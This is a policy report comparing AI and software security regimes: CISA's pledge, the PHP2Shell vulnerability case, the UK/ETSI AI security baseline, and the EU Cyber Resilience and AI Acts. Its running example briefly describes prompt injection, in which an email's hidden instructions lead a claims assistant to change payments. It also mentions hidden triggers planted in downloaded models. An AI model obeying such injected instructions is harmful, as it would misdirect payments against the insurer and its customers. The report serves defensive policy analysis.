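The pledge covered business software and cloud services but left out consumer devices. Two of its goals measure a producer by what its customers do, in keeping with CISA's principle that producers should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. A producer that wants more customers to patch might, for example, install updates automatically.

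Signing the pledge was voluntary, each company chose how to measure its own progress, and making little progress broke no law. The original draft was firmer, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that industry executives pushed back, and some companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate them by other means. The number of signatories rose from 68 at the launch to more than 250 by the end of Easterly's time as director. That number doesn't measure whether the products improved, and the companies that signed are probably not the ones with the worst security.

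The campaign then lost the people who ran it. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration. In April 2025 Lord and Zabierek accepted the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer. A month earlier BSA, the main trade group for business software, had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", without naming the campaign. CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

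CISA still publishes advice, including the May 2026 guidance on AI agents, but it has a smaller role in the government's AI policy. When the White House set up an AI task force in the autumn, officials left CISA out of their public discussions of it, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure.

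On 9 November 2026 Lord and Zabierek launched the Software Safety Institute, a nonprofit that will have to raise its own money. It aims to measure the state of software security, change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise what the public expects of software makers. Measurement would help with the problem Anderson described, that buyers cannot see the quality of software. One of the institute's first pieces of work was a response to a government request for ideas on the National Vulnerability Database, the official American catalogue of known flaws. Together with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, it proposed making software makers accountable for the accuracy of the records about their own products.

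### When AI finds flaws faster than customers can patch

Zabierek and Lord think AI has made their case more urgent. AI tools are now finding defects that have been in products for years, and customers can install only a limited number of patches. The best-known example so far is a pair of flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers named them PHP2Shell because they could give an attacker control of a web server.

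PHP's developers had seen signs of one of these flaws in 2024, when one of them came across it while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The PHP engine, which runs a website's programs, is written in C. If a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment, the engine could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could show that an attack would work, and every proposed repair threatened to break existing websites, open the way to new attacks or force changes on many outside programmers who write extensions for PHP. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work on a repair stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's development, called the delay "a structural failure".

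AI-assisted researchers then showed that an attack was possible. The security company Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. Anderson's arithmetic assumes random searching, which hardly describes this case. Defenders with good tools are likely to find the flaws that attackers would find, but attackers with similar tools can find them too.

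PHP's maintainers spent the next ten weeks preparing fixes and quietly supplying them to the largest web hosts. They published the fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, because details had leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

Website owners could not have prevented any of this. On one common type of server, the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran, so even flawless code gave no protection. Many owners also struggled to respond. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. One scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no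 longer receive repairs. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch. In November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

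But the expected disaster did not happen. Attackers did exploit the flaws, yet nobody had seen mass attacks by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the big hosts' secret head start, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) raised the possibility that the security industry had overreacted. Patching can evidently still work when a few large companies run most of the affected machines and have weeks of warning, but it does much less for the owner of a forgotten server.

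The United States government is relying partly on better coordination through its Gold Eagle programme, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that uses AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the official promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. In Zabierek and Lord's view, customers would still have to do the work of patching, even if they prioritised it better.

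PHP2Shell is less helpful to their case on funding, because the "producer" is a mix of volunteers and contractors who give their work away. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation received $730,534 in contributions in 2025, while the German government has budgeted €108 million to move its websites onto a single PHP application. AI has also added to the maintainers' work. Between July and mid-October they dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and a legal or moral duty would not have given them more time to work.

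The burden could fall on companies that make money from the free component. A firm that sells web hosting or a shop system built on PHP is a producer to its own customers, and it can pay for audits and maintainers' time. The Foundation has asked such companies for money. Anderson's reasoning suggests that many will decline, because each can benefit from repairs the others paid for.

Secure by design is also slow to help products already in use. Even if PHP's developers rewrote the engine in a memory-safe language, the 758,000 addresses on abandoned versions would keep running the old code until somebody replaced it. The only remedies for those systems are to patch, replace or disconnect them, and only the people who run them can do that.

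### Uses that the producer did not foresee

Producers can reasonably object to carrying most of the burden because they cannot know what customers will do with a product. The same database program may hold a bakery's orders or a hospital's records. The model maker in the invented example released a general language model and has never heard of the insurer, so it could hardly have planned for a claims assistant that reads strangers' emails and can change payments. If producers had to answer for every use, they might forbid the risky ones in their licences, charge everyone for protections that few need, or stop releasing general-purpose products.

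Supporters can reply that the most common flaws have little to do with how the software is used. SQL injection is a defect in both the bakery's database and the hospital's, and the producer can remove it without knowing about either customer. Where the danger does depend on the use, the producer can still choose safe default settings. If the contractor delivers the assistant with permission to read claims but not to change them, the insurer must then choose to grant any further access, and can read about the risk first. This is the idea behind CISA's "loosening guide", and the producer doesn't need to foresee what any particular customer will want.

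This reply works well for ordinary software but covers less of an AI system, because no model maker can yet rule out prompt injection for its customers. Much of the protection has to come from least privilege, which limits the system to the access it needs, and only someone who knows the insurer's business can set those limits sensibly.

Lord and Zabierek's principle is that responsibility belongs with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, so the insurer should answer for the access it grants, just as the database maker answers for SQL injection. The principle is harder to apply when several companies helped make the product. The model maker, the contractor and the cloud provider are all producers from the insurer's point of view, and each can plausibly say that another was better placed to act.

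## The case for a written baseline with duties for each role

The UK government and ETSI, a European standards organisation, agree that producers should build security in. But because an AI system has several producers, both also want a written list of minimum duties for each role. If the list requires a contractor to check a downloaded model, the contractor cannot later say it thought the model hub had done so.

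With a list, buyers would also know what to ask for. In May 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft code and a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39 per cent said no and 33 per cent were unsure, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Nearly half had no security practices specifically for AI.

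The draft was developed from the international guidelines of November 2023. It became a UK code in January 2025, an ETSI specification in April 2025 and a European Standard in December 2025. The provisions have barely changed since January 2025, so the most important decisions were made in 2024.

### From "you" to named roles

Agencies from 18 countries signed the 2023 guidelines, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published in full. The agencies distinguished a "provider", who builds and maintains an AI system, from a "user", who supplies its inputs and receives its outputs. They acknowledged that this simple arrangement was becoming uncommon because providers now build on other people's models, data and services, which makes it hard for end users to see who is responsible for security. They recommended that whoever provides a component should take responsibility for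 the security of users further down the supply chain. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell those users about it and advise them on using the component safely.

Almost everyone in a long supply chain is a provider under the agencies' definition, which includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. In the invented example, the model maker, the contractor and the insurer would all qualify. The guidelines address each of them as "you", so all three read the same advice to investigate suppliers and document the data, and none can tell which part of the work belongs to it.

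DSIT's draft kept much of the advice but assigned it to specific roles. "You document" became "Developers shall document", and other duties went to System Operators (deployers) or to what the draft called data controllers.

### Who backed the draft, and who objected

DSIT received 123 responses between May and August 2024, two-thirds of them from organisations. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 116 respondents answered the main question, which was whether they agreed with a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Of these, 80 per cent agreed, 11 per cent disagreed and 9 per cent did not know.

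That leaves only about 13 objectors. The reasons they gave most often were that a new standard was unnecessary or, conversely, that the requirements should be made compulsory at once. DSIT does not name them, but techUK (2024), the trade association for Britain's technology industry, published a summary of its own response. Most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, and only then to look for gaps. DSIT counts a trade association's response once, however many companies it represents, so the 80 per cent is a share of replies and only weak evidence of how much of the industry was in favour.

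Support for the draft's 12 principles ranged from 83 per cent, for the principle on securing the supply chain, to 90 per cent. Fewer respondents supported the division into roles, which is the most distinctive part of this view. Of 109 respondents, 62 per cent approved of it and 29 per cent did not. However, the most common complaint was that the draft needed more roles, so most of these critics probably wanted a finer division of duties, not a return to guidance that addresses everyone as "you".

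They were also divided on whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security. Only 45 per cent thought it was, while 32 per cent did not. DSIT called the 45 per cent a majority when explaining why it would put further detail into a separate guide.

### What changed between the versions

DSIT made its largest changes between the draft and the UK government's final code of January 2025.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Code, January 2025 |
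|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a developer | Whoever creates a model or system | Whoever creates or adapts one |
| Suppliers | Developers and deployers must hold suppliers to the security requirements they apply to other software | They must follow secure supply chain processes, and should ensure that outside providers follow the code |
| Poorly documented models | The developer must be able to justify using one | The deployer must be able to justify using one |
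| Public training data | Developers and data controllers must validate that it will not undermine their security | Developers must record where it came from and how they used it |
| File fingerprints (hashes) | One item in a list of recommended documentation | Developers must publish them for components they pass on |
| Logs | Deployers should log everything that goes into and comes out of the system | Deployers must log "system and user actions" |
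| End of life | No principle | A thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models |

The wider definition of a developer extends the code to the insurer's contractor. DSIT also replaced "data controller" with "data custodian" because "data controller" already has a meaning in data protection law.

Some of the changes made the code more realistic. Nobody can validate billions of web pages, but a developer that has kept a record of its sources can at least find out later whether a poisoned page was among them. Other changes moved work away from the supplier. The customer now has the duty to justify a developer's choice of a badly documented model, even though the developer knows far more about that choice.

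DSIT then took the code to ETSI, where industry helps write the standards and anyone can read them for free. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025). The committee renumbered the provisions, explained how the roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act, and left out a British table showing which kinds of company the code covers. It also listed 21 other documents as necessary for applying the specification, including frameworks by Google, Cisco and Amazon.

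ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) followed in December 2025 as European Standard EN 304 223. ETSI made those other documents optional reading, so a company can conform without working through them. The main change was in the text's status, as national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

### Five roles, thirteen principles and two verbs

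Developers, System Operators and data custodians carry nearly all the duties. The other two roles exist mainly so that someone has a duty to inform and protect the people in them. End-users are the employees and consumers who use an AI system, such as the insurer's claims staff. Affected entities are people and technologies that an AI system affects, whether or not they use it.

The thirteen principles follow the life of a system through five phases:

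- Secure design covers staff training, designing for security as well as performance, assessing threats, and keeping humans responsible for what the system does (principles 1 to 4).
- Secure development covers keeping track of models and data, protecting infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documentation and testing (5 to 9).
- Secure deployment has one principle, on informing end-users and helping them after an incident (10).
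- Secure maintenance covers updates and monitoring (11 and 12).
- Secure end of life covers the disposal or transfer of data and models (13).

Each principle contains between two and nine provisions. In its announcement of the April specification, ETSI (2025) counted 72 in all.

A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring a requirement, but DSIT expects anyone who claims to follow the code to meet every requirement. In the final text, 49 of the 72 provisions contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

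### The provisions that connect one party to another

Many of the duties concern a company's internal practices, such as training staff or keeping an inventory. Nine provisions matter more for the gaps between suppliers and deployers, because they make one party check another's work or pass something on. The UK code and the ETSI standard number these provisions differently but word them identically, except where each document refers to itself.

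| UK code | EN 304 223 | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 5.1.2-4 | A developer or deployer that uses an outside component assesses its AI security risks | Shall |
| 2.7 | 5.1.2-7 | A developer or deployer that works with an outside provider investigates that provider | Shall |
| | | It also ensures that the provider follows the code or standard | Should |
| 3.2 | 5.1.3-2 | The developer tells the deployer about threats it cannot resolve, and the deployer tells end-users | Shall |
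| 7.2 | 5.2.3-2 | A deployer that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model can justify this in writing | Shall |
| 7.3 | 5.2.3-3 | Developers and deployers re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Shall |
| 8.1 | 5.2.4-1 | The developer keeps an audit trail of the system's design and maintenance plans | Shall |
| | | It makes the documents available to deployers and data custodians | Should |
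| 8.1.2 | 5.2.4-1.2 | The developer publishes hashes for the model components it supplies | Shall |
| 9.2 | 5.2.5-2 | The deployer tests the system before using it, with the developer's support | Shall |
| 9.3 | 5.2.5-3 | The developer shares its own test findings with the deployer | Should |

Provision 3.2 is based on the 2023 guidelines, and prompt injection shows why it is useful. The insurer's contractor cannot stop a language model from obeying instructions hidden in an email. Under 3.2, the contractor must tell the insurer this, and should describe the possible consequences and recommend precautions. That warning gives the insurer a good reason to stop the assistant from changing payments. Without it, the insurer may not know about a danger that only the insurer can limit.

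The next table applies the standard to the whole of the invented supply chain.

| Party and role | Main duties | Evidence it owes to others |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker (developer) | Test the model's security before release; record the sources of its public training data | Required: hashes of the model files and a warning about unresolved threats. Recommended: test findings and design documents |
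| Public hub (no clear role) | None clearly assigned | None clearly assigned |
| Contractor (developer, and perhaps deployer) | Assess the downloaded model and the software packages; re-run evaluations; keep an audit trail of the fine-tuning | Required, to the insurer: a warning about unresolved threats, information on how the system uses data, and notice of security updates. Recommended: test findings and design documents |
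| Cloud provider (perhaps deployer) | Depends on its role and its contracts | Whatever the contract with the insurer specifies |
| Insurer (deployer) | Investigate the contractor; limit the assistant's access to claims; test it before launch; keep logs | Required, to its claims staff: warnings, guidance on use, and its reasons if it chose a poorly documented model |
| Insurer (data custodian) | Check that the assistant's purpose suits the sensitivity of the claims files | None expressly, though the contractor should verify that it has built in the controls the insurer specified |
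| Claims staff (end-users) | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access | None |

The contractor may have two roles because the definition of a System Operator includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. The cloud provider's role is less certain. It seems to be a System Operator because it runs the model on its own infrastructure, but ETSI mentions "cloud service operators" separately and recommends that developers and deployers write suitable contracts with them.

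### Gaps in the text

The baseline gives model hubs almost no duties. The UK government's draft excluded organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them, and the list of examples in its later version said they were "not likely to be in scope". ETSI dropped the list, and its April announcement includes vendors among those the specification serves, but it never created a role for them. If a hub learns that a popular model contains a hidden trigger, no provision clearly obliges it to warn the people who have downloaded the model, although this is one of the cases where a written duty would have helped most.

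A second weakness is that the standard makes some duties mandatory but only recommends or permits others. The insurer must test the assistant before launch, but ETSI only recommends that the contractor hand over its own test results and design documents. DSIT chose a recommendation for the design documents because of "potential complexities" for some developers. The contractor should also log changes to the assistant's standing instructions, but it can choose whether to show the insurer that log. The insurer has the least expertise, yet it must check the assistant without any guarantee of help from the contractor, which knows the most.

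More than a third of the provisions place a duty on developers and deployers together. A shared duty is often harmless, because each company has its own inventory to keep and its own incident plan to write. It works less well for access rights, where both must ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs. If somebody at the insurer grants the assistant full access so that a demonstration will work, both companies have broken the rule, and each can say it expected the other to narrow the access afterwards.

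A developer can also leave the data custodian out of discussions about what data a system needs. The draft required data controllers to take part in these discussions. The final text limits this requirement to custodians inside the developer's own organisation, because DSIT did not want to imply that outsiders had to attend. The insurer is outside its contractor's organisation, so unless their contract says otherwise, the contractor can decide how much of the claims files to use for fine-tuning without consulting the people who look after those files.

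The drafters also left some wording open to interpretation, so two companies could do very different amounts of work and both claim to conform. Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection and supply security updates "where possible". Deployers choose their controls based partly on cost and their own tolerance for risk.

The requirement that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" has the opposite problem. No system built on a language model can meet it literally, if only because of prompt injection. The drafters concede in another provision that some risk will remain whatever controls a company applies, so they presumably meant reasonable resistance, but they did not write that.

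The rule on logs became firmer but vaguer after the draft. A deployer that followed the draft's recommendation would have a record of which email the model had read when it changed a claim. Logging "system and user actions" might not produce that record, because an email from a stranger is arguably neither a system action nor a user action.

The definition of affected entities seems to contain a drafting error. It covers those who are "not directly affected" by an AI system or its decisions, which leaves out a customer whose claim an AI assistant has closed. She might count as an end-user instead, though she may not know she has used an AI system. The wording comes from the UK code and remains in the European Standard.

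Finally, a duty assigned to a company can still go unmet if no one inside the company is responsible for it. ETSI requires developers to keep development environments separate by technical means and to test an incident plan. Both requirements bear on the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But ETSI does not require the plan to name the person who can stop a test, and OpenAI seems not to have decided who that was.

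### How the defenders reply

DSIT left many of the terms open because the same provisions have to suit both a local council with a chatbot and a company that trains large models. A rule precise enough for one would be wrong for the other, so DSIT removed fixed periods from the draft, such as a review of training material every six months.

The detail went into a guide that DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, applies the provisions to four situations:

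- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model
- a software company that trains an open model further to detect fraud
- a company that sells access to a large model of its own
- a small organisation that develops an open-access model

The fraud detector is similar to the insurer's case. The guide also defines some vague terms more precisely. For example, "regularly" means anything from continuously to weekly where the risk is high, and quarterly or yearly where it is low.

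This is a fair answer for a contractor that wants to do the work properly but does not know how. It helps the insurer less, because Sotiropoulos offers only examples, and a company may meet a provision in some other way. He also leaves it to standards bodies and certification firms to work out how to verify that a company has met a provision.

A defender of the standard can point out that a buyer can make its recommendations on sharing information binding by contract. The insurer could require its contractor to follow every "should" in EN 304 223, which is much easier than drafting its own security terms. This works because the insurer pays the contractor, but it doesn't bind the model maker, which gave its weights away and has no contract with anyone in the chain. ETSI itself warns that some of the provisions for developers are "less applicable" to open-source models.

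The UK government expects two of its other codes, one on software and one on how boards govern cyber risk, to cover vendors that only resell models. It describes the AI code as an addendum to the software code. This fills part of the gap but adds paperwork. Some respondents found the number of codes confusing, and techUK thought using the AI and software codes side by side would take significant effort.

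Nobody has a good figure for what the baseline costs. DSIT asked organisations whether it would have financial or other effects on them, and 62 per cent of the 65 that answered said yes, but very few supplied numbers. DSIT replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security. This is plausible for a large company with valuable data. For a small firm that might never suffer a serious attack, whether the baseline saves money depends on how likely an attack is and how much the baseline reduces that likelihood, and DSIT estimated neither.

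In ETSI's announcement, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee responsible for the European Standard, called it a "common, rigorous foundation". National bodies have to adopt the standard, so it is becoming common, but its rigor will depend on what an assessor accepts as "proportionate".

### Adoption in 2026

National standards bodies were quick to begin adopting the ETSI standard. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia issued the text as a national standard in January. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), shows no linked directive or regulation. Companies in the EU have binding duties under other laws, but this standard does not create them. National adoption shows that standards bodies are meeting their obligations, but it doesn't show whether companies have changed how they work.

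According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026), Britain plans to bring its own code into line with the European Standard. ETSI was then still developing TS 104 216, the companion document on assessing whether a system conforms. Without an agreed method, assessors have to devise their own and may reach different verdicts on the same system.

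In January 2026 ETSI published a related specification, TS 104 008, which sets out a way to audit AI systems continuously as they change. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* describes the specification's purpose as supporting compliance with the EU's AI Act. In June ETSI added TS 104 033, a security baseline for the computing platforms on which companies train and run models (SecurityWorldMarket, *ETSI releases standard on Securing AI computing platforms*, 2026). The insurer can ask its cloud provider, whose duties under EN 304 223 are uncertain, to meet this baseline.

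Dividing duties by role has spread beyond ETSI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has its own catalogue of AI security controls in 18 areas, and in June it issued separate instructions for companies that train and distribute models, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). This supports the view that a single list for everyone is not enough, but it also means that a model maker may face several lists, which was one of the objectors' worries in 2024.

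There is much less evidence about companies themselves. In 2024 DSIT said it intended to monitor how many organisations adopted the code and whether it worked. Those figures would be better evidence than more national adoptions. Certification firms have started to sell assurance for AI. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that BSI, the British standards body, launched schemes in October for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. A contractor could hold a certificate for its model's performance without ever having told the insurer about prompt injection.

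## The case for making the baseline law

EN 304 223 and CISA's pledge are voluntary. People who want a legal baseline argue that the companies that choose to follow voluntary requirements tend to be those that already take security seriously. Other companies have little reason to follow them if Anderson was right that buyers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones. A legal minimum also protects careful suppliers, because competitors can no longer undercut them by skipping the same security work.

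A law is also harder to abandon than a campaign like CISA's, though legislators can still delay it, as the EU did with part of its AI Act in 2026.

The EU's main law on product security is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to its preamble, legislators acted because products had widespread vulnerabilities and unreliable updates, and users lacked the information to choose secure ones, which is close to Anderson's diagnosis. They also wanted one set of rules across the EU, so national governments cannot add their own security requirements for selling a product. Any buyer, public or private, may still ask for more.

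### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU whose normal or foreseeable use involves a connection to a device or network. This includes products as different as baby monitors and database programs. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation products are exempt because they have their own security rules. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever develops a product, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name.

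Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, software counts as a product if the customer receives it and runs it. The European Commission published guidance on this point in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that software that runs remotely usually falls outside the act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an app installed on a phone is a product, while software that the user only accesses over the internet is not.

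An exception covers remote services that a product needs in order to work. If a maker of smart home devices also runs the cloud service that owners use to control them, that service is part of the product, but a cloud service that another company designed independently is not.

This boundary matters a great deal because many people use AI only as an online service. The act covers a company's chatbot app for phones and the servers the app depends on, but it seems not to cover the same company's chatbot in a web browser. Whether the act applies to a model could therefore depend on how a customer reaches it. Larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate EU directive, NIS2, but those duties concern how a company protects its own systems.

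### What manufacturers must do

Annex I of the act contains the essential requirements, which turn much of CISA's advice into legal duties. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must arrive with secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users, protect the data it holds, record security-relevant activity and accept security updates. The manufacturer must also:

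- draw up an SBOM that lists at least the product's main components
- test the product regularly and fix vulnerabilities without delay
- publish information about the flaws it has fixed
- have a policy for handling reports from outsiders

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as the product is likely to be used if that is shorter, and must tell buyers when support will end.

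These requirements are goals, and each manufacturer uses a written risk assessment to decide how to meet them. The Commission's guidance leaves manufacturers less freedom than EN 304 223 does. Orrick reports that a manufacturer must measure the remaining risk against a legal threshold, not against its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. For example, the maker of an email-reading assistant cannot eliminate prompt injection, so it could have to remove the assistant's ability to make payments.

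Manufacturers must also exercise "due diligence" when they build other people's components, including free ones, into a product. The act's preamble suggests looking for the CE marking, by which a maker declares that its product meets EU rules. It also suggests reviewing the component's update history, searching public vulnerability databases or running further tests. A manufacturer that finds a flaw must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written.

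This means the company that sells the finished product must check what went into it, a duty that suppliers and customers might otherwise leave to each other. But the suggested checks work best on known flaws. Apart from further testing, they would be unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger in a model, and a search of vulnerability databases would not have caught the malicious LiteLLM releases during the two hours or so that each was available.

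### Reporting since September 2026, and the rest in December 2027

Manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event since 11 September 2026. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that someone has reliably been shown to have used in an attack. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the timetable is:

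1. An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. A final report, due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

Manufacturers must report through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so a company that sold a web shop system containing PHP would have had 24 hours to report once it learned that attackers had used PHP2Shell against the system.

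The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 shows a limit of the rules on severe incidents. The definition of a severe incident includes an event that puts malicious code into a product, but the attack affected LiteLLM's free version. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that offers both a free and a paid version has only lighter duties for the free one. Those duties do not begin until December 2027.

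Most of the act, including the essential requirements and due diligence, applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those duties unless someone substantially modifies them. The Commission treats later downloads of an unchanged version as the same product, so an old program could stay on sale for years without meeting the essential requirements. A security patch does not usually count as a substantial modification, so manufacturers can repair old software without losing the exemption.

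The highest fines are for breaching the essential requirements or the manufacturer's main duties, and can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which may worry a manufacturer more than a fine. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Open source and its stewards

The first draft of the act alarmed people who give software away. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that it might become financially liable for products that companies had built with its code. Volunteers have no sales revenue to pay for legal compliance, so they might stop publishing.

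Legislators responded by limiting the act to software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The act does not cover people who publish free code without making money from it, or who contribute to projects that others control. They can accept donations and remain outside the act as long as they do not intend to make a profit. Charging for the software brings them under the act, and using it to sell other services can too.

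Open-source software stewards fall between volunteers and manufacturers, and have lighter duties than manufacturers. A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The PHP Foundation appears to be one. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited flaws and incidents, but they face no fines and may not use the CE marking.

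This answers the original objection fairly well. It also puts the main burden on the companies that profit from free components, as Anderson's reasoning would suggest. But these companies must report flaws to the maintainers without having to pay them, which could add to a workload like the one that invalid reports created for PHP in 2026. The duty to share fixes should help, and the act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security checks for free software, which the software's commercial users could fund.

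### Articles 15 and 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI according to its use. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of products that already have safety rules, such as lifts. Others are used for listed purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider, who is normally the developer, must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidential data. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but an email that makes an assistant approve a claim is an attempt to change its output.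 The word "appropriate" leaves as much room for argument as "proportionate" does in EN 304 223, but a provider who breaches Article 15 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

Article 25 deals with the supply chain. A deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
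- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

For example, the insurer might buy a general assistant to summarise letters and later use it to set health insurance premiums. The insurer would then be the provider, with duties to document the system and meet Article 15, even though it had not trained the model and might know little about it.

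The EU amended the act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments give such a company a clearer right to help. The original provider already had to cooperate with the new one. Now it must, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the original provider can avoid all of this by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so suppliers have an obvious reason to include that statement in their standard terms.

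Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information, access and assistance they will give. The Omnibus added AI models to the parts covered. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. A company that lets anyone download its model's weights would probably be unable to negotiate with every provider, so it could not comply unless its licence terms count as a written agreement.

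DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that contracts will have to settle who is responsible for testing, logs, model updates and help after an incident. Such terms would make some of EN 304 223's recommendations binding. But contract terms depend on bargaining power, and a mid-sized insurer has little when dealing with a large AI company.

### What makers of general-purpose models owe downstream

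Most large language models are general-purpose models, which can serve many different purposes. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the makers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build on them. It must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limits, and it covers, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

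The required list does not include security test results, so a contractor could receive everything the law requires without learning how often attackers succeeded in hijacking the model. Makers of models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights do not have to give downstream companies any of this documentation, though they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

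The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the act classes as posing "systemic risk" and whose makers must also protect the model and the computers it runs on. Other open models are exempt on the grounds that anyone can inspect them. A well-equipped laboratory can, but a contractor with two weeks to finish a job cannot, because the weights do not show which web pages went into training or whether someone has planted a trigger.

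### New dates, and how the two acts fit together

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether standards were available, subject to final deadlines. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

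| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for putting the revised Product Liability Directive into national law |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 11 December 2027 | Most of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

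A high-risk system already on the market before its start date can stay there, and the provider can keep selling the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For systems sold to private customers, the rule encourages suppliers to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, which is a poor incentive when defences change every few months.

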